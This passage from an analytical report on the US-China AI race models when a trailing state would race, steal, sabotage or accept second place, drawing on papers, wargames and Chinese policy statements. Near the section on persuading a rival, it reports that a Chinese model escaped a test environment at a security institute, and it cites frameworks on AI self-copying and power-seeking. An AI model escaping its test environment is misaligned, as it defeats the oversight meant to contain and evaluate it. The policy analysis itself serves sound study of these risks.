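| Covert sabotage | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A state that is far behind almost never succeeds by racing. Theft also succeeds less often, because the state may lack the chips and engineers to use what it steals. The chance that sabotage succeeds stays the same, assuming it depends mainly on the leader's defences.

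At a small gap with S at 0.5, for example, racing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.20, where 0.10 is the cost of racing.

| S | Gap | Racing | Theft | Covert sabotage | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Small | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.09 | Acceptance |
| 0.1 | Large | −0.095 | −0.03 | −0.09 | Acceptance |
| 0.5 | Small | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Racing |
| 0.5 | Large | −0.075 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Theft |
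| 1 | Small | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 | Racing |
| 1 | Large | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Covert sabotage |

When the stakes are low, the state accepts second place at either gap. When they are higher, it races if the gap is small. At a large gap, it steals if S is 0.5 and turns to sabotage if S is 1. Racing is never worthwhile at the large gap, however high the stakes, as in the patent race. Unlike the laggard in the patent race, though, this state can still try to avoid the loss through theft or sabotage.

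The state switches from theft to sabotage at an S of 0.7, but even at an S of 1, sabotage is worth only 0.03 more than theft. If the state expected retaliation to raise the cost of sabotage from 0.12 to above 0.15, it would steal instead.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats the chances of success as fixed, but the leader would react and could change them. In Harris and Vickers's model, the leader tries hardest when its rival is close. If that extra effort cut the follower's chance of racing successfully from 0.6 to 0.4 at the small gap, theft would become the better choice whether S was 0.5 or 1, because it is cheaper. The leader could also make second place more attractive. At the large gap, an offer worth 0.2 to the follower, perhaps a deal to share technology, would beat every other option.

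The trailing state can also take more than one action. Suppose it is far behind, S is 1, and theft and sabotage succeed or fail independently. If it tries both, it has a 44 percent chance that at least one works. Its net gain is then 0.27, compared with 0.18 from sabotage alone.

A state may also be wrong about the gap, or unsure of it. If S is 1 and the state thinks a small gap and a large one are equally likely, racing is worth 0.225, theft 0.25 and sabotage 0.18, so it steals. A joint test that confirmed the size of the gap would lead the state to race if the gap were small and to sabotage if it were large. A state that wrongly believed the gap was small would race and lose 0.05 on average.

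### Whether the gap is closing or widening

Two countries that are both nine months behind can have very different prospects. Suppose one was 18 months behind a year ago and the other was three months behind. If these trends continue, the first will draw level in a year and the second will be 15 months behind.

A country that is catching up has good reason to wait, since an attack or a risky crash programme could reverse a trend that already favours it, while a country that is losing ground has reason to hurry. In the example with S at 1, the best response is worth 0.50 at the small gap and 0.18 at the large one. The pressure to act is therefore strongest for a state that is still close but expects to fall far behind, a position similar to Japan's in 1941.

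A state that is already far behind has less reason to hurry, because it has almost no chance of winning the race. It may still want to act before the leader's AI becomes good enough to block sabotage or make retaliation worse.

A single joint test measures only the size of the gap. The two governments would have to repeat it to learn whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and even then a short trend could mislead them. According to published estimates, the gap between China and the United States has changed direction twice since the start of 2025.

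A slow change also gives the trailing state more warning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a leader could gain a decisive military advantage by pulling away gradually. The losing states would see defeat coming and could steal the technology or intervene well before then. The benefits of gradual progress would also spread across borders, so a country could stay competitive without having the most advanced AI.

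### Whether the gap comes from ideas or computing power

Whether progress spreads across borders depends partly on what the leader has more of. Ideas spread easily, through hiring, published papers and rivals' products. Aghion and his co-authors model this by giving the laggard some chance of catching up even if it spends nothing on research. In the Zurich experiment, that chance was 30 percent a round. Firms tend to be closer together in technology in industries where copying is easier.

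Computing power does not spread the way training methods do, because two countries cannot use the same chip at the same time. A leader with more chips can also run more experiments, which may give it more new ideas.

Changing one number in the example shows how much the cause of the gap could matter. Suppose the gap is large but comes mainly from ideas, so that theft works 40 percent of the time instead of 20. With S at 1, theft is worth 0.35, far more than sabotage. Now suppose the gap comes mainly from computing power, so that stolen ideas are of little use and theft works only 5 percent of the time. Theft is never worthwhile, and sabotage becomes the best response at any S above 0.4, instead of 0.7.

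A leading state can influence the cause of the gap. American export controls on chips make the gap depend more on computing power, which is harder for China to copy. With the example's numbers, this would protect the lead but make sabotage more tempting. Selling chips would have the opposite effect and would also speed up the rival's AI. Most real gaps have both causes, and analysts disagree about how much of China's remaining gap comes from a shortage of chips.

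### When the trailing state still thinks it can win

Katzke and Futerman ask how the United States could race to superintelligence without provoking an attack. They assume that whoever built it first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that a rival such as China would see that as a threat to its survival. The United States could then avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning the race.

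They reject the idea that rivals might not understand, because then the United States would have no reason to race against them. They think secrecy would probably fail, since a project of this size would show in its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The remaining possibility is a close race, in which a rival who believes it can still win has less reason to attack, because attacking would put that chance at risk.

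The choice also depends on whether rivals can steal from the American project. If they can, they will keep pace and the lead will be worth little. Katzke and Futerman expect military intervention to become more likely if rivals can't steal. The example gives the same result, since a state that is far behind and cannot steal has only sabotage left.

A close race is also dangerous, because it would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only a large enough lead allows full precautions. A leader that wants to be safe from both accidents and attack therefore needs a lead that is wide enough for precautions but narrow enough to leave its rival some hope of catching up. Such a lead may not exist. If the rival loses hope once it is six months behind, and the leader needs nine months for its precautions, every possible gap is dangerous.

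The argument depends heavily on the winner gaining a decisive military advantage. If coming second in AI brings losses but no decisive military disadvantage, a state that loses hope of winning can accept that. Katzke and Futerman also mention a war game in which states that were behind regularly went to war. But the game was about a race to extremely powerful AI, so it is weak evidence of what governments would do if they did not expect such AI soon. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off if neither raced.

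### Which thresholds anyone has measured

Aghion and his co-authors define the gap between firms as how far the average firm in an industry falls short of the most productive one. Gaps were wider in more competitive industries, and industries with smaller gaps produced more patents at every level of competition. These are industry averages, so they don't show how far behind a firm must be before it gives up. The laboratory studies can't show this either, because the players were no more than one step apart in about 80 percent of the observations.

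The thresholds in the patent race and in the AI models come from assumptions. Firms in the patent race quit when they are two steps behind because they can take at most two steps in a period, and nobody can say how many months of AI progress make up a step. The thresholds for the deal in which a leader shares older discoveries are also measured in steps and depend on assumed costs and rewards. Fudenberg and Koh give their cutoffs as formulas and chose the values in their examples for illustration. Katzke and Futerman do not say how close a race would have to be for the trailing state to keep hoping. The six and nine months above are invented, as are the example's chances and costs.

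History also doesn't show how far behind a state must be before it gives up. The Soviet Union was about four years behind with the atomic bomb and seven with computers, and it gave up on neither. A late atomic bomb could still deter an attack, whereas a firm that finishes second in a patent race has nothing to sell. A state may therefore keep going when a firm equally far behind would quit, if being late still gets the state most of what it wants.

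## How the regime's view of the stakes changes the choice

A state that is late to an important technology may still get most of what it wants from it, depending on what its leaders want. Suppose three governments each learn from a joint test that their best model solved 70 of 200 problems and the rival's solved 160.

A government that sees AI as an industrial tool will ask what its own model can already do in factories and hospitals. It can tolerate being behind, because the country that invents a tool does not always gain the most from using it. It will spend on adoption and copy the leader where copying is cheap.

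A government that expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage will see the same scores as a threat to its survival. It will race if it thinks it can catch up, and consider theft or sabotage if it thinks it can't.

A government that mainly fears losing control of AI will worry about the 160 more than about the difference. An uncontrolled system could harm every country, whoever built it, so this government will want both sides to slow down. If the leading country refuses, the same fear gives the government a reason to attack, even if it doesn't care who wins.

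Most governments probably hold a mix of these beliefs. Two recent models therefore use separate quantities for the value of winning and the harm from a disaster.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to take every precaution. A state that pauses is slower but can still win. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 percent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

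A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Both states lose an amount C in a disaster, and C can be greater than 1 because human extinction would be worse than defeat.

Suppose the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. Racing alone would raise the frontrunner's chance only from 88 to 97 percent, so the laggard has much more to gain by breaking a pause.

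If the winner takes everything, pausing is worth 0.12 to the laggard. When C is 2, racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or about 0.21, so the laggard races. When C is 5, racing is worth about 0.04, so the laggard pauses.

The table shows how large C must be before a state pauses, according to their formulas. The trailing state has the 12 percent chance given above.

| Winner's advantage | Level states, rival pauses | Trailing state, leader pauses | Trailing state, leader races |
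|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

A state that sees little advantage in winning pauses readily, but one that expects the winner to take everything pauses only if it fears disaster much more. Being behind also increases the fear needed for a state to pause. If C is 2 and the winner takes everything, two evenly matched states could settle on a joint pause. With the gap shown in the table, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

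The last column is the most discouraging. A trailing state that fears losing control will still race against a racing leader unless it thinks disaster would be many times worse than victory would be good. Otherwise, it will hold back only if it believes the leader has really stopped.

Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier. If that uncertainty doubles, the bar for a pause between evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.8, because sprinting then does less to improve a state's odds.

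The model leaves out money, theft and sabotage, and assumes both states judge the disaster equally bad. If only the leader feared disaster, it might pause alone while its rival raced. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but they rely mostly on American polls, open letters by Western researchers and the creation of AI safety institutes in allied countries. Little of this evidence concerns Beijing, although China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023.

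### When racing stops being the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two equal countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons or war.

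Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of being first. That country gets 76 on average, minus the loss that acceleration causes both countries. If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and gets 60 on average. Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore better only if the shared loss is below 16. If being second is worth 80, perhaps because the second country could buy or copy the technology, restraint is better whenever the shared loss is above 4.

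If its rival accelerates, a country always does worse by holding back, however high the shared cost. The rival has already exposed both countries to the danger, so holding back only lowers a country's own chance of being first. If the shared cost is 25 and being second is worth 20, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 19, and one that also accelerates gets 35. When the shared cost is above 16, both countries may hold back or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

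Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as several would. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on who wins, so in their view a frightened state can lower it by pausing alone. The truth is probably in between, since two reckless projects are likely to be more dangerous than one.

The RAND report also models a version of the game in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds. Suppose the shared cost is 10, low enough that both countries would race in a single-round game. Restraint can still last if steady development yields more in each round than sprinting does, for example because hurried products sell badly. It must yield about 0.7 more if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when leaders think AGI is far away.

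Because the two countries in the RAND model are equal, it can't show whether the trailing one would behave differently.

### What Chinese officials say they want

Chan, who thinks Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming to achieve AGI. American Affairs similarly says that perhaps the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is something like electricity.

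Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper, get people to use them, and put AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are trying such robots on assembly lines. Adoption suits a country with strong factories and too few advanced chips, so China's choice to pursue it may reflect what the country can do as much as what its leaders believe.

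Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, recounts that at a Washington event that year, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked from the audience why the American lead in AI had not already done more to destabilise relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and believed what the leading laboratories said about AI, he would find the lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered. The simplest answer is that Xi did not believe the laboratories. The Diplomat reported in December 2024 that many researchers in China thought Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the importance of AI.

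Chinese officials have since said much more about the dangers, as the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes. In September 2024, a safety framework overseen by the internet regulator listed the risks that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In a July 2026 speech, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. 新华社's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on the speech by China's state news agency, calls AI a new engine of growth and says it should be a trusted tool.

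In mid-November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. Its website, 求是网, repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

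求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) calls for firm safety limits and room for industry to experiment, but does not propose slowing down. It suggests building trust between countries through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. In September, Beijing had already dismissed American calls to slow AI development, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

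That refusal does not prove the fear is insincere. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state that sincerely fears disaster still races if it doubts the leader will stop.

### What Chinese military writers say

Chinese military writers describe the stakes more starkly than economic planners do. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, mainly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Most of the writers measured China against the United States and were more interested in catching up than in overtaking it.

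The number of articles rose sharply from 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset Strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military lead. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. That year Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that the army could catch up gradually in vehicles and communications, but that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

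Two other writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder, but few of the articles were as cautious. People who publish on military AI probably already believe in it, and the articles do not state the army's official position. Still, they suggest that China's reaction to a joint test could depend on who interprets it for Xi. An industry minister might see the result as a reason to keep building robots, while a general who agreed with Hu would see it as an emergency.

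### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese leaders treat AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one plan. The Beijing city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it announced measures to explore new paths to AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage.

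Some of this evidence is weak. The Jamestown article infers AGI ambitions from a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI but did not use the term AGI. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so many documents can be read either way.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence of interest in AGI. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan calls for exploring paths to AGI and mentions general-purpose large models separately. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

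Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come through robots that learn from acting in the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a path to AGI in its own right. If so, some of the factory robots that seem to show a modest industrial aim are also part of the AGI effort. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, holds that China is pursuing AGI and the spread of AI at the same time.

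Qian adds that Chinese laboratories do much of what American ones call recursive self-improvement, using AI to help build better AI, but don't use the phrase. Counting mentions of AGI in official documents would miss two examples. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

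In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses four ways of interpreting events in China to judge whether the country is pursuing AGI. Stokes concludes that a "messy" mixture of all four describes China best. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

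His conclusion fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no. It also means that predictions about China go out of date as its leaders' view of AI changes. By most accounts, they saw AI mainly as an industrial tool in 2024, but their own journal now publishes articles about an intelligence explosion. A test showing a large gap could therefore prompt a different response now than it would have then.

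### What Washington believes

American politicians and companies more often describe AI as a race that one side will win. After the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited Alibaba's plan to develop superintelligence with an investment of more than $53 billion. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading.

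American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with certainty that the winner will take everything. Trump said after meeting Xi in November 2026 that superintelligence "may be too super". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that panellists discussing AGI cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

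CNAS also disputes the idea that AGI brings dominance automatically. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means, which might sometimes be impossible. Even so, CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing it. American analysts usually discuss theft and sabotage as things China might do to the United States. CNAS's advice that Washington prepare to do both suggests that these responses come from a belief about the stakes, whatever the type of government.

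### Politics at home

Chinese leaders also judge AI by what it might do to Communist Party rule. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called it an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026). Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the aim of preserving Party control. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI everywhere in the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

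China would find it very hard to side with the leader in AI, because American chatbots would answer questions that the Party censors. The Party's desire for control can also slow China's own efforts to race. The Diplomat reports that regulators stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group when the company grew too powerful. As Beijing tightened its regulation of technology companies, the money that venture funds raised in yuan fell from $125 billion in 2017 to about $5 billion in 2024. A shared test that showed China far behind would force the Party to choose between giving its companies more freedom and keeping them under control.

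Leaders also differ in how far ahead they plan. An American president has at most eight years in office and faces congressional elections every two, so a policy that pays off in 2035 gets little political support. Xi has had no term limit since 2018, so he can wait longer for Chinese chip factories to catch up. Patience makes restraint easier if AGI is far off, but a leader who expects to be in power when AGI arrives has more reason to fear being second.

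Prestige can make a state race for something that has little practical value. Drexel notes in *Promethean Rivalry* that the nuclear and space races mattered for national prestige well beyond their direct military or economic value. The Moon landing, for example, gave the United States no new weapon. A government that mainly wants prestige may be easier to satisfy, since it can look for a different contest that it expects to win, such as humanoid robots.

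Companies influence what governments believe, partly out of self-interest. An American AI company that wants public money or lighter regulation gains if officials think China is close behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

In China, scientists have gained influence more quietly. Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act and adapt in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Qian finds that the Five-Year Plan's list of AI technologies closely matches ideas that Chinese scientists had already linked to AGI. State-backed laboratories also present AGI research as a way to meet the government's targets for using AI in industry. After a bad result in a joint test, Chinese leaders would probably consult scientists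 whose laboratories needed money.

### The risk of persuading a rival

A leading state that wants an agreement on AI safety has to convince its rival that AI is dangerous, but in trying it may instead convince the rival that the AI race is worth winning. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not seem to take AGI very seriously. He warned that if China started to, it would have to pay more because it had started late, and dangerous outcomes would be very possible.

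The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* show how a half-persuaded rival could be more dangerous than one that is not persuaded at all. Suppose the trailing state in the table sees AI as an industrial tool and puts the winner's advantage at 0.3 and the harm from a disaster at 0.5. If the leader offers to pause, the trailing state does better to pause too. Now suppose the leader convinces it that superintelligence is possible, that the winner would take everything, and that the harm from a disaster would be 2. The trailing state now races even if the leader pauses, because it would have to put the harm at 3.6 or more to do better by pausing.

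Neither model includes attacks. But RAND's work on preventive war found that belief in decisive military advantages makes an attack more likely, so the same half-persuaded state might also consider sabotage.

The subject of a joint test could matter as much as the score. The 200 security problems show how useful a strong model would be as a weapon, which makes winning look more valuable. The regime would learn more about the harm of losing control from a test of whether models escape from their testing environments or resist shutdown. China has such evidence about one of its own models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

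The leading state is also poorly placed to argue for slowing down, because a slowdown would preserve its lead. When Anthropic called for slower development, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. In 2024, Chinese regulators had already written their own account of how AI could escape control, and a Chinese official can cite it without seeming to repeat an American argument.

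## Whether a state picks one response or several at once

A government that learns it is behind in AI can combine responses, which include racing, accepting second place, stealing and attacking. Stalin's crash programme for the atomic bomb included spying from its first day. Most formal models of AI races leave out these combinations. Crisis games give players more choices, but an online experiment shows more precisely what people do when they fall behind.

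### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play in pairs, each running a company that competed to develop a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

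The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent. If both players always choose safe development, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins, has a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets fewer than 9. If the trailing player also makes one unsafe choice, the players tie and the trailing player can expect 54. Falling behind therefore gives a player a strong reason to take risks, especially as the loser can't suffer a setback.

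Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and each player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group later, and their other findings come from exploring the data. Those findings are weaker because a search through many possible relationships usually turns up a few by chance.

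The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the player's odds of choosing it too nearly doubled (the coefficient was about 0.6), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The player's position in the race mattered less. Being a full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two fullest analyses and by about a quarter in the other. Only the larger effect was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cutoff, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the smaller one). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen safe development. When the player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had chosen safe, players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose unsafe development again.

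The paper's title therefore overstates its results, though the game's rules may partly explain the gap. A player can fall behind only by choosing unsafe development less often than the opponent, so the players who are behind tend to be the cautious ones, and their caution could hide a real tendency to gamble when losing. The analysis that reached significance took account of each player's first choice, which removes some of this problem. Because of the same rule, winners made more unsafe choices than losers, and would have done so however the players reasoned.

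If governments behaved like these players, a trailing state would respond more to what the leader did after a joint test than to the scores. The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern, since Beria asked for draft decrees only when Truman announced the American programme. But the players were private individuals, 44 percent of them South African, and the risk they took fell only on themselves. They also couldn't steal, attack or leave the race, so the experiment is evidence about how recklessly a state would race, but not about what else it would do.

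Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated players who follow simple rules, including copying the opponent's last move. Two copiers who start with the same kind of development, safe or unsafe, stick with it for the whole race. Copying after a safe start did best when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The simulation matched the real players best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it explains only part of what they did.

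### What players recommend in a crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" games offer a wider choice. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, counted 52 two-hour games across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in all, or about 13 players a game. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of games has since reached the hundreds, and some players have come from partner countries.

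In RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, which it ran six times, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help. Nothing in the scenario shows the players that the United States is behind, and the company's claim suggests the opposite. The scenario therefore tests how people react to the fear of falling behind, which is a weaker prompt than confirmation that they are behind.

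Predd and colleagues report that the players often wanted to race in several ways at once. The players recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give laboratories sensitive or even classified government data. They disagreed about how to deal with China. Speeding up American work and countering Chinese progress both appealed to players who worried more about China than about AI's threat to humanity. Players who put safety first would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

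Players who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted to move faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Agencies rely partly on those procedures to learn what other agencies are planning. A government that skips them is more likely to run a spy operation and a negotiation that ruin each other.

Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, starts closer to confirmed inferiority because the American players learn that China has a superior AI for cyber operations. Its results were among those RAND had not yet published when Girven wrote.

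"Intelligence Rising" is an older tabletop game in which teams run governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project's six years of simulations support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. By the end of 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games. Teams often reached international agreements but doubted that they would hold, and the facilitators came to see cybersecurity as critical to AI development. The same games therefore contained both cooperation and reasons to fear theft or sabotage. These are the facilitators' impressions, however, and they don't show how often one team signed an agreement and also broke into a rival's laboratory.

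A much larger and more controlled wargame tested a narrower question about hacking and nuclear weapons. Its 580 players, in 115 teams, faced crises between two comparable nuclear states. The designers varied only whether a team's own nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking and whether the team could hack the other side's. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some moved towards automating launch decisions or delegating them. Teams that could hack the enemy tended to trust the hack too much and planned more aggressive attacks. If states behave like these teams, a government that develops a means of sabotage only as insurance may become more willing to attack.

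### Advice for a United States that trails

Most writing about states trailing in AI assumes that the trailing state is China. Jacob Stokes of CNAS also considers what Washington should do if China reaches AGI first, perhaps through a surprise breakthrough in a field such as robotics. He recommends several responses at once. Besides the preparations for theft and intervention, they include balancing short-term and long-term investments in AI, keeping American technology out of China's AI development, and opening diplomatic channels to Beijing that cover AGI.

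Stokes wants Washington to consider measures ranging from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez.com. Wilkins (2026) describes the report as a call for the United States to start preparing drills, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

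He thinks theft would be legally and morally defensible because of China's alleged record of stealing American technology. But in practice, the United States has not for decades organised its intelligence services to collect technological secrets. Recruiting sources inside a foreign laboratory can take years, so a state that starts only after a joint test shows it is behind will probably be too late. This is a good reason to prepare several responses at once, even for a state that hopes to use none of them.

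Preparing to attack draws condemnation that preparing to spy mostly doesn't. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that hitting data centres for what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness". The US think tank's proposal to strike Chinese data centres reached Chinese readers within days. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, reported Hartung's criticism and objected that the plan used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian buildings.

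Washington and Beijing announced their standing dialogue on AI about three weeks later, so one think tank's advice did not stop the talks. Beijing would find the same exercise harder to overlook if the Pentagon ran it.

### Responses that help each other

Racing and stealing combine best. A state that races has engineers who can understand what its spies steal, and those engineers can use stolen results to decide which experiments to skip.

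In the earlier example, a state that is far behind and sees the stakes as the worst possible lost 0.05 by racing alone and gained 0.15 by theft alone. If racing also gives the state the chips and skills to use what it steals, so that theft works 40 percent of the time instead of 20, doing both is worth 0.28, more than any single response. A crash programme that has almost no chance of catching up by itself can therefore still be worthwhile.

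Spying also helps a state prepare for sabotage, as the MAIM ladder assumes. An employee who can copy a laboratory's training data can often alter it too.

Cooperation can help a state steal technology. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed its first agreements with the United States to limit nuclear missiles, and the better relations that followed brought more Soviet delegations to American factories. Weiss's account of the Farewell documents mentions a Soviet guest at Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Accepting limits on missiles did not discourage the Soviet Union from stealing other technology.

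Racing can also help a state join the leader. Britain got American warhead designs only after it had built its own bombs, which made it a partner worth having. A middle power with one good AI laboratory may likewise get better terms from Washington than one with none.

### Responses that get in each other's way

Theft and sabotage share sources, but if either is discovered, the other becomes harder. In the same example, trying both was worth 0.27, assuming they succeed or fail independently. If the theft instead puts the leader on guard and lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 30 percent to 20, trying both is worth 0.19, hardly more than the 0.18 from sabotage alone. If the chance falls to 15 percent, trying both is worth only 0.15, and the state should not attempt the theft.

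Sabotage can also damage what the state hopes to copy. If Chinese agents secretly sabotaged an American training run, Chinese companies that distilled the resulting model might copy its faults into their own.

A state can't easily threaten the leader's data centres while asking it to share its models, but it can sometimes steal from a friendly protector without losing its support. In 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who had been selling secrets to Israel, and American military aid to Israel continued. Washington valued Israel for other reasons, but it would have little reason to forgive a rival.

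Mixing responses does the most damage to deals in which the leader gives the trailing state technology in return for restraint. The trailing state gains by taking the technology and racing in secret until the leader finds out. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to develop them, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. When a rival accepts second place, the leading state therefore has to consider what else the rival is doing.

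A state can also end up with a mixture of responses that nobody chose as a whole. China's chip funds, its companies' distillation and its safety talks with Washington involve different people with different aims. An American observer may mistake the separate actions of several ministries and a few firms short of chips for a single strategy.

### What players from one country cannot show about another

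RAND's players nearly always act for Washington. In "Robot Insurgency", a sister scenario to "Two Moonshots" that RAND ran four times, they again play the Principals Committee. These games are useful for learning how American officials might behave if the United States fell behind. But no Chinese team responds to the players' recommendations, so they can propose sabotaging a Chinese project without facing consequences in the game.

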